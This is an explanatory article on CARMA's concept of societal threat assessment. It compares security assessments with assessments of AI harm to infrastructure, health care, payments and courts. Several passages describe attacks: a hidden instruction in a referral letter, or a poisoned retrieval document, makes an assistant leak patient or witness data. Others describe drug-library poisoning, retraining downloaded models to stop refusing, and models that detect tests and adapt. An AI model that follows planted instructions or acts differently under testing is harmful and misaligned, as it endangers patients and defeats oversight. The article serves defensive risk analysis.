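# Societal threat assessment: examining how AI systems could harm the structures society depends on

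## What a societal threat assessment is

A societal threat assessment examines how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could exploit, worsen or create weaknesses in the structures society depends on, such as the power grid, payments, courts or public health. The term comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy think tank. CARMA's home page, *Managing the Risks of Transformative AI*, gives the organisation's mission as lowering the risks that powerful AI poses to humanity and the biosphere.

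CARMA set out the idea on the website of a project called PRA for AI. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method for working out how accidents happen and how likely they are. According to PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a societal threat assessment "examines how AI systems themselves could exploit or amplify vulnerabilities" in society's critical structures, whereas a traditional security assessment protects the AI system from outside attack. A critical structure is a system or institution whose failure would cause wide harm. CARMA lists four routes to such harm, each of which a simple case can illustrate:

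- Direct harm: an attacker uses an AI system to break into the controls of a power grid and shuts it down.
- Cascades through interconnected systems: the blackout stops card payments and water pumps, which nobody attacked.
- Amplifying existing vulnerabilities: floods of machine-written falsehoods wear down trust in institutions that many people already doubted.
- Creating new vulnerabilities: most hospitals in a country start to read scans with the same AI model, so that one flaw in the model becomes a flaw in all of them at once.

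The routes overlap. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid harms the grid directly, becomes a cascade when the outage stops the water supply, and may have worked only because the utility ran old software. The list is therefore more useful for helping assessors think of possible harms than for classifying incidents.

CARMA uses the word "threat" broadly. Its framework covers misuse, loss of human control over an AI system, unintended side effects and the slow decay of institutions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), the project's main paper, defines the "societal threat landscape" as the set of pathways through which AI systems could harm society or the biosphere that supports it. In one example, where nobody intends harm, a microbe that an AI system optimised for farming spreads out of control, crowds out native organisms and disrupts the soil's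 nutrient cycle.

### Hazard, threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as a storm that brings down a hospital's power line. Security analysts use "threat" more narrowly to mean an actor with the intention and the capability to do harm, such as a gang that wants a ransom and can break into the electric utility's control system. The storm and the gang can cause the same blackout, but only the gang will respond to the hospital's new defences by trying something else. A vulnerability is a weakness through which a hazard or an attacker can cause harm, such as a backup generator that nobody has started for two years. The consequence is the harm that follows, such as ventilators stopping and ambulances having to drive to the next town.

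In a societal threat assessment, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that international standards also contain a second definition. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses.

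Security analysts often write the relationship as a product:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

The US Department of Homeland Security and US intelligence agencies typically frame risk this way. *Converging Risks* (2026), published by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, applies the formula to AI. In its version, threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weak points in technology, institutions, infrastructure and human-machine teams. Consequence ranges from casualties to lost trust and long-term damage to institutions.

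To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has one long blackout every five years, its generator fails to start one time in ten, and each such failure causes two deaths. With the likelihood of the storm in place of the threat, the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04 deaths a year, or one death every twenty-five years. If regular testing cuts generator failures to one in a hundred, the risk falls tenfold, even though the storm is as likely as before. The Federation makes the same point with polio. Vaccination made populations less vulnerable and reduced the effective threat, so the risk fell steeply although the virus survived.

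AI complicates this scheme because it can raise all three factors at once. The Federation's analysts expect it to make malicious states and groups more capable, add complexity and opacity to systems that are already hard to oversee, and leave less time to respond. In the hospital's case, an AI tool that finds flaws in the utility's software would raise the threat. An AI dispatcher that no operator fully understands would add a vulnerability, and a fault that spreads faster than staff can react would make the consequence worse.

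The Federation calls the formula "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". Multiplying averages is safe only when the factors are independent, and attackers who choose vulnerable targets make them dependent. Suppose one hospital has a dead generator, another has a perfect one, and a gang blacks out one of the two hospitals each year. On average, each hospital faces half an attack a year and has a vulnerability of one half. Multiplying these averages gives a quarter of a disaster per hospital per year, or one every two years for the pair. But the gang knows which generator is dead and always picks that hospital, so the true figure is one disaster a year, twice the estimate.

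The Federation's reasons are roughly that attackers adapt, weaknesses shift when defenders respond, and one event's consequences can provoke the next. With highly autonomous AI, the terms may even merge, since weak oversight is a vulnerability that could turn the system itself into the threat. Another obstacle is that nobody has a failure rate for public trust in the courts to put into the formula. The formula still helps people decide where to intervene. During the Cold War, hotlines between governments made them less vulnerable to misreading each other, while treaties limiting arsenals aimed to contain the consequences of a war.

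### From reactors to AI systems

CARMA took its method from industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic. Apostolakis, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, what the consequences are, and how likely it is. Wisakanto and colleagues trace its rise to the Apollo space programme. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a landmark in the method's use in nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

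A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards. For the hospital, the disaster is that the ventilators stop, which requires both the grid *and* the backup to fail. The backup fails if the generator does not start *or* the fuel has run out *or* the switch between the two supplies sticks. An event tree works forwards from the blackout, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Engineers assign a probability to every branch and multiply the probabilities along each sequence. They have analysed chemical plants and the International Space Station this way, and Youngblood (2017) drew on NASA's guide to write a guide for offshore facilities. Some aviation requirements limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour.

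This works because engineers can list a reactor's parts and look up how often each one breaks. Jackson and colleagues stress that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues add that nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, that its behaviour changes whenever a developer retrains it, and that it may fail in ways no designer thought of. The damage from an AI system also has no obvious boundary, because the system can change the setting in which it operates, whereas engineers understand the limits of the harm an exploding rocket can do.

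CARMA therefore kept the practice of tracing accidents step by step, but asked assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise probabilities. It also chose breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for a first scan of a large field, though it leaves any single pathway with little support.

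Some of the team worked on risk in other fields before moving to AI. According to CARMA's *Our Team*, its founder, Richard Mallah, headed enterprise risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis, and Joe Rogero, a co-author of the paper, was a reliability engineer. The team's first product was a workbook, essentially a large guided spreadsheet. The assessor picks a feature of an AI system, writes scenarios in which it leads to harm and rates each one, and the workbook compiles a report card. PRA for AI released a first trial version on 21 October 2024 and a revision on 19 November. The project's page still lists June 2025 as the expected date of the next version. Wisakanto and colleagues released their paper on 25 April 2025.

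### The complaint about existing tests

Dissatisfaction with how developers and auditors check AI systems motivated this work. CARMA argues that existing techniques "fail to capture the scope of the risks", and Wisakanto and colleagues make this argument for each method in turn.

Safety benchmarks score AI systems on fixed sets of test tasks. A higher score often reflects a more capable model without showing that it is safer, and new benchmarks can become too easy within months. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour. If they fail, the behaviour may still exist, because they may not have tried the right thing, and capable models can sometimes tell they are being tested and adapt. Auditors inside a company get good access but lack independence, while outside auditors are independent but have less access. Both tend to look at only a handful of threats. The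 paper makes similar objections to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Assessors can make the argument easier by defining that use more narrowly than the ways people will actually use the system.

The objection that matters most for society is that even a perfect test of a model covers only the model. It might show that a system can find flaws in industrial software, but not which utilities run that software, which hospitals depend on those utilities, or how long the hospitals could operate without them. Wisakanto and colleagues find that no existing method offers a structured way to trace an AI system's capabilities to their effects on economic, legal and social systems.

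The gap is real, but it is less fair to criticize the tests for it, since most of their designers never set out to fill it. CARMA also has its own method to promote. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* compares the available methods on criteria such as coverage of the threat landscape and attention to severity, and rates PRA the most balanced. The ratings rest on expert judgment, and CARMA chose the criteria. The same page acknowledges that benchmarks and evaluations "get much of the way there" for risks that testers can readily reproduce, such as deepfakes. A societal threat assessment needs those results in any case, because they are its only evidence of what the AI system can do.

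*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the debate over human extinction has too few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. A year after CARMA's paper, Ziosi and colleagues still judged the use of established risk methods on the most advanced AI to be "comparatively limited".

### How established the term is

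"Societal threat assessment" is hardly an established term. It is the phrase of one organisation, CARMA, which has not settled on it. *Introducing Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, an early 2025 draft by Wisakanto, Casheekar and Mallah, used the phrase "societal threat surface". By April this had become "societal threat landscape", and the corresponding step of the method was called "societal threat landscape analysis". The website and the April paper both describe a fuller paper on that landscape as forthcoming, but as of December 2026 CARMA appears not to have published it. The main definition of the term is therefore a few paragraphs on a website.

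Ziosi and colleagues cite the framework, and Jackson and colleagues describe it at length and approvingly. Neither is quite an independent endorsement, since CARMA is among the affiliations of Ziosi's group and Wisakanto is one of Jackson's colleagues.

The practice of societal threat assessment is much better established than the term. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic risk" with state-of-the-art methods, but doesn't define those methods. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what they are. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the findings of 86 papers into 13 categories of systemic risk, from environmental harm to loss of control. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, prefers "structural risk"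 for the large-scale effects of building AI rapidly into social, political and economic life. *TASRA*, which Stuart Russell co-wrote, classifies "societal-scale risks". Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 separate taxonomies and frameworks, so the variety of terms is not surprising.

These names cover different risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines systemic risks as those that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems, and treats deliberate misuse as a separate category. Jackson and colleagues discuss systemic risk assessment mainly in relation to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are forms of misuse. CARMA's term covers both planned attacks and unintended decline.

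## Protecting AI from attack and protecting society from AI

CARMA defines societal threat assessment by contrast with security assessment, which protects an AI system from attackers. Many incidents clearly fit one or the other. A competitor who steals a chatbot's code harms its owner, while a gang that uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a power station harms the public. But someone who tampers with a hospital's AI system to hurt patients harms both the owner and the public, so it is less obvious which kind of assessment should cover it.

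### Where the two assessments differ

| Question | Security assessment | Societal threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors want to protect? | The AI system, including its data and the service it provides | People, institutions, infrastructure and the biosphere |
| Who or what is the threat? | An attacker, such as a thief, a spy or an angry employee | The AI system, the people who misuse it, or the way others have come to rely on it |
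| Where does the analysis stop? | At the edge of the system, or of the organisation that runs it | Where the harm stops |
| What counts as failure? | Someone reads, alters or blocks what they should not | People come to harm, whether or not anyone broke in |
| Who bears the loss? | Mainly the system's owner and its customers | Anyone, including people who have never used the system |

Security specialists usually sort failures into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a hospital's AI system, these would mean that a stranger reads patients' records, someone alters them, or staff cannot get into the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, uses the word "threat" only for events that affect one of these properties. Under that definition, an AI system can give every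 patient bad advice without there being a threat, as long as nobody has tampered with it.

The boundary is harder to draw than the table suggests. Ziosi and colleagues explain that an organisation normally draws it according to its role, such as AI developer or customer. With the most advanced AI, one company may play several roles, and others may adapt its model for uses the company never planned. There is no standard method for listing which products depend on which, so problems can go unnoticed where products connect.

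A societal assessment has to reach further. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard, IEEE 7010-2020, whose list of people affected by self-driving cars includes taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and pedestrians. An expert could assess the security of a car's software well without speaking to a taxi driver. "Where the harm stops" is a principle more than a working rule, since assessors will run out of time and money long before they have traced all the effects of self-driving cars.

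A risk assessment can reach different results depending on whose losses it counts, even when everyone agrees on the facts. One established way to set a limit on risk is to ask how much an organisation could lose without endangering its own stability. Suppose a company worth $10 million runs an AI system that could cause either a $10 million accident or a $1 billion accident. Either would bankrupt the company, and its owners would lose about $10 million, so the two accidents are equally bad when judged by the owners' loss. But in the $1 billion accident, the other $990 million in losses falls on people who had no part in the decision to run the system.

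### One AI system, assessed twice

Suppose a company sells an AI prescribing assistant to 200 hospitals, most of those in the country. The assistant reads a patient's record and any letters from other doctors, looks up drugs in a reference library and suggests a prescription. A doctor then approves it.

The company hires a security team to look for ways an attacker could compromise the assistant. The team finds that too many people can edit the drug library. An attacker could make the assistant recommend the wrong dose by adding a false entry to the library or by corrupting the training data, which is harder to trace. Specialists call this poisoning. The team advises the company to check where its data come from and to let only a few pharmacists change the library.

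The team also worries about the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. A thief could break into the company's servers and copy them. A competitor could get something similar through distillation, which means asking the assistant a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft, illustrates how hard distillation is to spot. The AI developer Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges of this kind to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI was reportedly handling more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. At that scale, 3 million queries are about 0.15% of one day's traffic, and the sender can spread them over months.

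The team's last finding is that a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction telling the assistant to send patients' records to an outside address. The assistant has to read the letter to do its job, and it may follow the hidden instruction. Rescorla describes the same problem with AI agents that summarise emails, and reports that nobody knows how to eliminate it. Current best practice is to assume that the model will sometimes misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The company therefore removes the assistant's ability to send anything outside the hospital.

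Now suppose the company fixes everything on the list, and the health ministry asks a second team for a societal assessment. This team starts with the patients and their medicines. It finds that many younger doctors have never worked out a difficult dose without the assistant, and that few hospitals have rehearsed a day without it. It also finds that the assistant can cause a shortage without malfunctioning. When a common antibiotic runs short, the assistant correctly recommends the best substitute in all 200 hospitals on the same morning, and the country runs out of the substitute by evening.

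The societal team would care about the drug library too, but because of the combined harm across hospitals. If a false entry causes one extra death a year in each of the country's 200 hospitals, probably no hospital will notice, but the country will lose 200 people a year.

The two teams would rank their findings very differently. Stolen weights might top the security team's list, because a rival with a copy could ruin the company. Patients would hardly be affected, since the stolen copy would mostly do the same prescribing work. The antibiotic shortage would top the ministry's list but be missing from the security team's, because no attack caused it. Security teams often rank weaknesses with schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. Khlaaf considers such scores subjective and poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system can do.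 The ministry's team, however, would probably never have found out who could edit the drug library, because that takes someone who examines the software.

Some security researchers have started to trace how attacks on AI systems can harm people and society. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on attacks and defences and links each kind of attack to its possible effects on people. One half of the map covers the properties an AI system should have, such as integrity and accuracy. The other half lists 36 kinds of harm outside the system: 12 to its users, 13 to people who don't use it, nine to society and two to the company that provides it. In one example, an attacker plants instructions that take control of a chatbot and make it produce disinformation, which then misleads people who have never used the chatbot.

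Kato and colleagues also recognise that an AI system can do harm when nobody has compromised it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware needs it to be accurate and available, so better security for the chatbot may even help the attacker. This view of security is much broader than the one in CARMA's contrast.

The map still reflects its origins, because its only countermeasures for harm to medical care and critical infrastructure are ways to defend the integrity and availability of the AI system. It leaves out backups outside the AI system, such as a spare generator or a pharmacist who can work out a dose by hand. The map's links are also based on the researchers' own reading of the literature, and it doesn't estimate how large or how likely any of the harms are.

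### Four hard cases

CARMA's main example blurs the line it draws between protecting AI from attack and protecting society from AI. Wisakanto and colleagues use a poisoned knowledge base to illustrate a risk pathway, the chain of causes that leads from an AI system to a harm. An attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults. When the system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, the planted text prompts it to forward sensitive data to someone who has no right to see them, which harms people's privacy.

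A security assessor would describe the same events in the same order, and the final harm, a breach of confidentiality, is a standard category of security failure. The societal assessment adds very little in this example because it stops too early. Suppose the AI system belongs to a court, and the data are the addresses of protected witnesses. A security team could close the case after finding and deleting the planted document, but a societal assessor would want to know whether witnesses in other trials will now refuse to testify. CARMA seems to accept that the attack on the AI system is only the start of such a problem, since PRA for AI includes an attacker bypassing a model's safeguards among the events an assessment can begin with.

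The theft of a company's most capable model may endanger society about as much as another company's decision to publish an equally capable model for anyone to download, although only the theft is a security disaster. Rescorla explains that people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests without making it much less useful. Nobody can recall a model once it is public. Publication could expose society to more danger than theft, because a thief has reasons to keep the model to himself.

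The harm a stolen model could do to society depends on what it can do and who obtains it. A stolen prescribing assistant is a commercial problem, but a stolen model that can find flaws in power station software is a danger to the public. The AI Security Map shows how easily this difference can be overlooked. Kato and colleagues link the leaking of a model's details to privacy, copyright, reputation, psychological effects and legal compliance. That entry omits cyberattacks, although elsewhere the map shows that a loss of confidentiality can contribute to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

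An AI system can also do damage when it is secure and works as its makers intended. For example, a developer might train a chatbot for teenagers to keep them talking, and the users might then sleep less and see less of their friends. A security assessor would have nothing to report if nobody had broken in, the conversations were private and the service never went down. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers must consider harm that comes from a system's purpose itself, so a system that meets its specification can still be unsafe.

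Wisakanto and colleagues call these dangers "competence-based hazards", in which an AI system succeeds at something people do not want. They expect these hazards to cause more harm than failures at something people do want. This is only a prediction, though competent systems plausibly do more damage because people give them more to do.

When a system built to maximise engagement harms its users, it can be unclear whether anyone is an attacker. Rescorla discusses such systems under malicious model providers, but concedes that the line is difficult to draw. A company may not want to hurt its users but still choose to ignore evidence that it does. A societal assessor can record the harm without first settling what the company intended.

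The two kinds of assessment overlap most when an AI system runs part of a critical structure. If a utility uses AI to balance supply and demand on a power grid, protecting the AI system from attack also protects the grid. But the AI system can also fail without an attacker. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed and that models in essential services can drift over time. For example, a model that learned last year's demand for electricity may make worse and worse predictions as households buy electric cars.

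The right response to an attack may also depend on whether the aim is to protect the AI system or society. If a security team suspects an intruder in an AI system that balances a power grid, it will want to disconnect the system at once. That protects the grid only if someone in the control room can balance the loads by hand. Architects face a similar conflict when they decide whether electric locks should stay shut in a power failure to keep burglars out or open so that people can escape a fire.

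The utility and the public also have different amounts at stake. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a blackout is one in ten each year, and a blackout costs the utility $50,000 in unsold electricity and its customers $5 million in spoiled food, idle factories and cancelled operations. A backup control system that costs $20,000 a year would halve the chance of a blackout. It would save the utility an average of only $2,500 a year, so the utility would lose money by buying it, but it would save customers an average of $250,000 a year.

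### Different subject or different victims?

These cases suggest that the assessments may differ in subject, with one covering attacks and the other covering effects on society. Or they may cover much the same events and differ only in whose losses they count.

If a law made the owner of an AI system pay for every harm the system causes to anyone, with no escape through bankruptcy, much of the disagreement between the two assessments would disappear. The utility would buy the backup control system. A developer would fear the theft of a model that can attack power stations far more than the theft of one that writes prescriptions, and the court would worry about its future witnesses. In these cases the two assessments covered the same events and differed only because they included different losses.

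The chatbot for teenagers would still pass its security assessment. Its developer would now badly want to find the harm, but searching for intruders would not reveal it, because there are none. The developer would need people who study how the chatbot affects its users. The antibiotic shortage is the same kind of problem. Protecting society from AI therefore also differs in subject matter from protecting AI from attack, because it includes harm that occurs without an attack.

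A serious security incident can also do almost no harm to society, as when a rival copies the prescribing assistant and patients notice nothing. CARMA is therefore right that neither assessment can replace the other, but its contrast makes them look more separate than they are. Where they overlap, the two teams can share evidence about how an attack would work, as long as each estimates the losses separately.

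Assessing how AI could harm society has practical value even when the AI itself is well secured. Rescorla concludes that developers cannot realistically stop sophisticated users from misusing models, partly because such users can turn to models that anyone can download. Managing the risk then means dealing with the effects of misuse. For a power grid, that could mean patching the utility's software and rehearsing a blackout, whichever model the attackers use.

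### How governments divide the work

Official documents rarely use CARMA's term, but many of them contain both directions. DHS (2024), the US Department of Homeland Security, announced guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in April of that year. According to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, they divide the risks into three categories, which the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had developed:

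- Attacks using AI, such as AI-assisted break-ins and scams that target the staff of a utility.
- Attacks targeting AI systems, such as manipulating an algorithm that a utility depends on.
- Failures in AI design and implementation, such as poor planning that leads an AI tool to malfunction.

Two of these categories concern harm from AI, and only one concerns harm to it. According to SecurityWeek's summary, that one covers only AI systems that support critical infrastructure, so the department is interested in these systems because of what depends on them. The guidelines thus come close to a societal threat assessment for physical infrastructure, but they largely leave out public trust and the courts.

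They also don't clearly cover the antibiotic shortage, which involves no attack on AI or with it. Calling it a "failure" stretches the word, because the assistant gave each hospital correct advice. The definition of safety in the guidelines themselves, DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk*, could cover such a case. Under that definition, a system is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

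Part of this division also appears in CISA's plan for AI. The aims listed on its *Artificial Intelligence* page include protecting AI systems from cyber threats and deterring people from using AI against critical infrastructure. Those aims do not cover failures that happen without an attacker, but the agency's joint guidance with Australia does.

The *Cyber AI Profile* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is written from the point of view of an organisation that adopts AI. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks. The first is security assessment in the ordinary sense. The third concerns harm from AI, because the AI system belongs to the attacker. The potential victim in both is the organisation, so a document can deal with harm from AI without assessing society's losses.

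According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile's area on securing AI systems includes both AI that balances loads on power grids and AI that answers customers' first enquiries. The two raise many of the same problems for an organisation's security staff, but for everyone else a failure of the first means a blackout and a failure of the second means a longer wait on the phone.

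The profile is unfinished. Farmer and Abutouq explain in *Cyber AI Profiles* that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish an initial public draft after that. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise what participants said about the preliminary draft at a January 2026 workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

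The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both protecting society from AI and protecting AI from attack in a single chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the chapter, lists "systemic risk assessment" and "security mitigations" among its contents. Systemic risk is harm from AI, and the EU's AI Act connects it with large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The security mitigations protect the AI itself, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that developers must guard against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the models' life.

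It makes sense to consider protecting AI from attack together with protecting society from AI because model weights can be stolen. A developer may spend months teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief who has the weights can undo that work. Theft therefore matters to the public as well as to the developer, and security is one way to reduce systemic risk.

The Code, however, covers less than CARMA's framework. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. If the prescribing assistant were built on such a model, the chapter would apply to the company that supplied the model, but it would not require the hospitals to find out how they would cope without the assistant.

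Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code, but signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but that the EU's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date.

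### Is this only safety and security again?

A safety engineer might object that none of this is new. In March 2023, more than a year before CARMA released its first workbook, Khlaaf defined safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from harming the system. CARMA's contrast is almost identical. If societal threat assessment is simply safety assessment, the new name could lead people to overlook decades of experience they need.

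Khlaaf gives "red teaming" as an example of a borrowed term that can mislead. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but AI developers use the term for something closer to safety testing. A hospital told that a model has been red-teamed could wrongly conclude that the model resists intruders. "Threat assessment" has a similar problem, since it sounds like a search for enemies but also has to cover cases with no attacker, such as electric cars that confuse a forecasting model.

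Part of the reply is that people use "safety" and "security" in two different ways. Khlaaf separates them by the direction of the harm. Rescorla, following what the draft calls the conventional but not universal usage, separates them by whether anyone is malicious. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of event:

| | Someone means to do harm | Nobody means to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to the AI system** | A thief copies the model's weights | A flood destroys the servers |
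| **Harm from the AI system** | A gang uses AI to shut down a power grid | An AI system sends 200 hospitals after the same scarce drug |

Khlaaf would call the top row security and the bottom row safety, while Rescorla would call the left column security and the right column safety. The example of the gang with the power grid is therefore a safety problem for Khlaaf and a security problem for Rescorla. CARMA's term covers the whole bottom row, whichever meaning of "safety" the reader has in mind. This is a modest advantage when the readers include both engineers and police officers.

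It doesn't completely answer the objection, because the bottom row is still just safety in Khlaaf's sense. Khlaaf also thinks a safety assessment can include the study of attacks, since a threat can count as a type of hazard. CARMA mostly expands the scale of the assessment. Safety engineers have usually assessed one kind of machine in a known setting, while CARMA wants to follow the effects of a general-purpose AI system through the economy, the law and public trust.

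Khlaaf makes a strong argument against that ambition. A safety assessment needs an operational design domain, which is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in the snow. Aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and nobody certifies "generic" vehicles for every possible purpose. Khlaaf concludes that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess without such limits, and recommends a separate assessment for each intended use.

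CARMA would answer that unintended uses are often the ones that matter. An assessor who studies only the prescribing assistant's intended use, one patient at a time, will miss the antibiotic shortage. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and propose sampling the possibilities systematically. But a sample gives no assurance about the harms it leaves out, so Khlaaf's demand for limits is hard to dismiss.

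Assessors can partly meet that demand by defining the scope of the assessment around the structure instead of the AI system. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, but a health ministry can list its hospitals, count its antibiotic stocks and find out which wards could manage for a week without AI.

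## Which structures of society count as critical

A government that wants to assess threats to the whole country must first decide what counts as critical, including whether dams, courts and the public's trust in elections all belong on the list. Officials and researchers have organized such lists by industry, by the services that must keep running, or by the kind of breakdown they fear.

### Lists of sectors

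The idea of critical infrastructure draws heavily on wartime bombing strategy. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the few industrial sites whose loss would cripple the enemy's economy. They had trouble finding such sites, and the enemy often adapted to the damage.

A US statute passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors. Seven provide utilities, transport or communications: energy, water, dams, nuclear power, transportation, communications and information technology. Four produce goods: chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, and food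 and agriculture. The other five are financial services, health care, emergency services, government facilities, and commercial facilities such as shops and hotels.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law, covers 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Space has no sector of its own in the United States. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reports that the White House left it out when it revised its policy that April and kept a sector list more than ten years old. The EU also lists public administration, while the US government sector consists of nearly 900,000 buildings and other constructed assets. An AI system that sent every taxpayer the wrong bill would cause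 a failure of public administration without damaging any of those buildings.

Sector lists easily turn into inventories of objects. The US Department of Homeland Security's database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations individually. The department's inspector general found no assurance that the database included the most critical assets.

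The department later set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 its priority list contained 1,404 assets. But the thresholds apply to one asset at a time. CISA officials told government auditors that an attack on many organisations at once could matter nationally even if the damage to each one stayed below the threshold. The false entry in the prescribing assistant's drug library is such a case, because no single hospital would reach the threshold.

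### Lists of functions

In 2019 CISA published a list of what the country needs to keep doing, whoever does it. CISA's *National Critical Functions* contains 55 functions of government and business whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating for the country. They fall into four groups:

- Connect, such as providing internet access and satellite navigation.
- Distribute, such as transmitting electricity and moving cargo by rail.
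- Manage, such as conducting elections, providing medical care and enforcing the law.
- Supply, such as producing food, water and housing.

CISA (2019) drew up the list with all 16 sectors and federal, state and local agencies to see risks that cut across industries. The change also affects what planners try to achieve. As the Congressional Research Service explains, protecting assets means finding and hardening the most important ones, while protecting a function means arranging the system so that no single asset is so important. For example, a city with one bridge could protect the asset by posting guards on it, or protect the function by building a second bridge.

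The words "corruption" and "dysfunction" are especially useful for assessing AI. A prescribing assistant that answers every question promptly but recommends wrong doses is dysfunctional, even though it has not been destroyed and is hardly incapacitated.

### Lists of breakdowns

CARMA starts from what society could lose. Wisakanto and colleagues sort the results of an assessment into six dimensions:

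- Social fabric: people lose their connections with each other, their trust and their sense of belonging together.
- Economy: financial structures and economic institutions fail.
- Critical infrastructure: essential services break down, or an intruder compromises them.
- Governance: political and administrative structures deteriorate or collapse.
- Environment: natural systems and ecosystems degrade.
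- Public health: health care collapses and the population's health declines widely.

The assessor decides which dimensions each scenario belongs to. A break-in at a power station would go under infrastructure, and a disinformation campaign might go under governance. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that this sorting "relies heavily on assessor judgment". It is meant to avoid a single total score, which would hide the difference between an AI system that endangers the grid and one that endangers elections. A regulator or company can replace the six dimensions with its own.

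### One payment failure, three lists

Suppose most of a country's banks use the same AI model to screen card payments for fraud. After an update, the model starts to decline a third of legitimate payments, even though nobody has attacked it and every machine is running.

The US sector list places this problem under financial services, which is the Treasury's responsibility. That is useful because the Treasury knows which banks to call. But the company that hosts the model may belong to the information technology sector, and the supermarkets with queues at the tills are commercial facilities. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for both of those sectors. An official who looks only at banks could miss that they all depend on one supplier.

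CISA's list of functions separates payment, clearing and settlement from consumer banking. An assessor who starts there would care less about who owns the AI model that approves payments than about how else people could pay. The assessor would check whether shops still accept cash, whether cash machines hold enough of it, and whether banks could go back to an earlier version of the model. The weakness of this approach is that a function can work well overall while failing some people completely. If the model declined only 2% of payments, nearly all of them from recent immigrants, the total volume of payments would look almost normal. The assessor would have to find that harm under another function, such as preserving constitutional rights.

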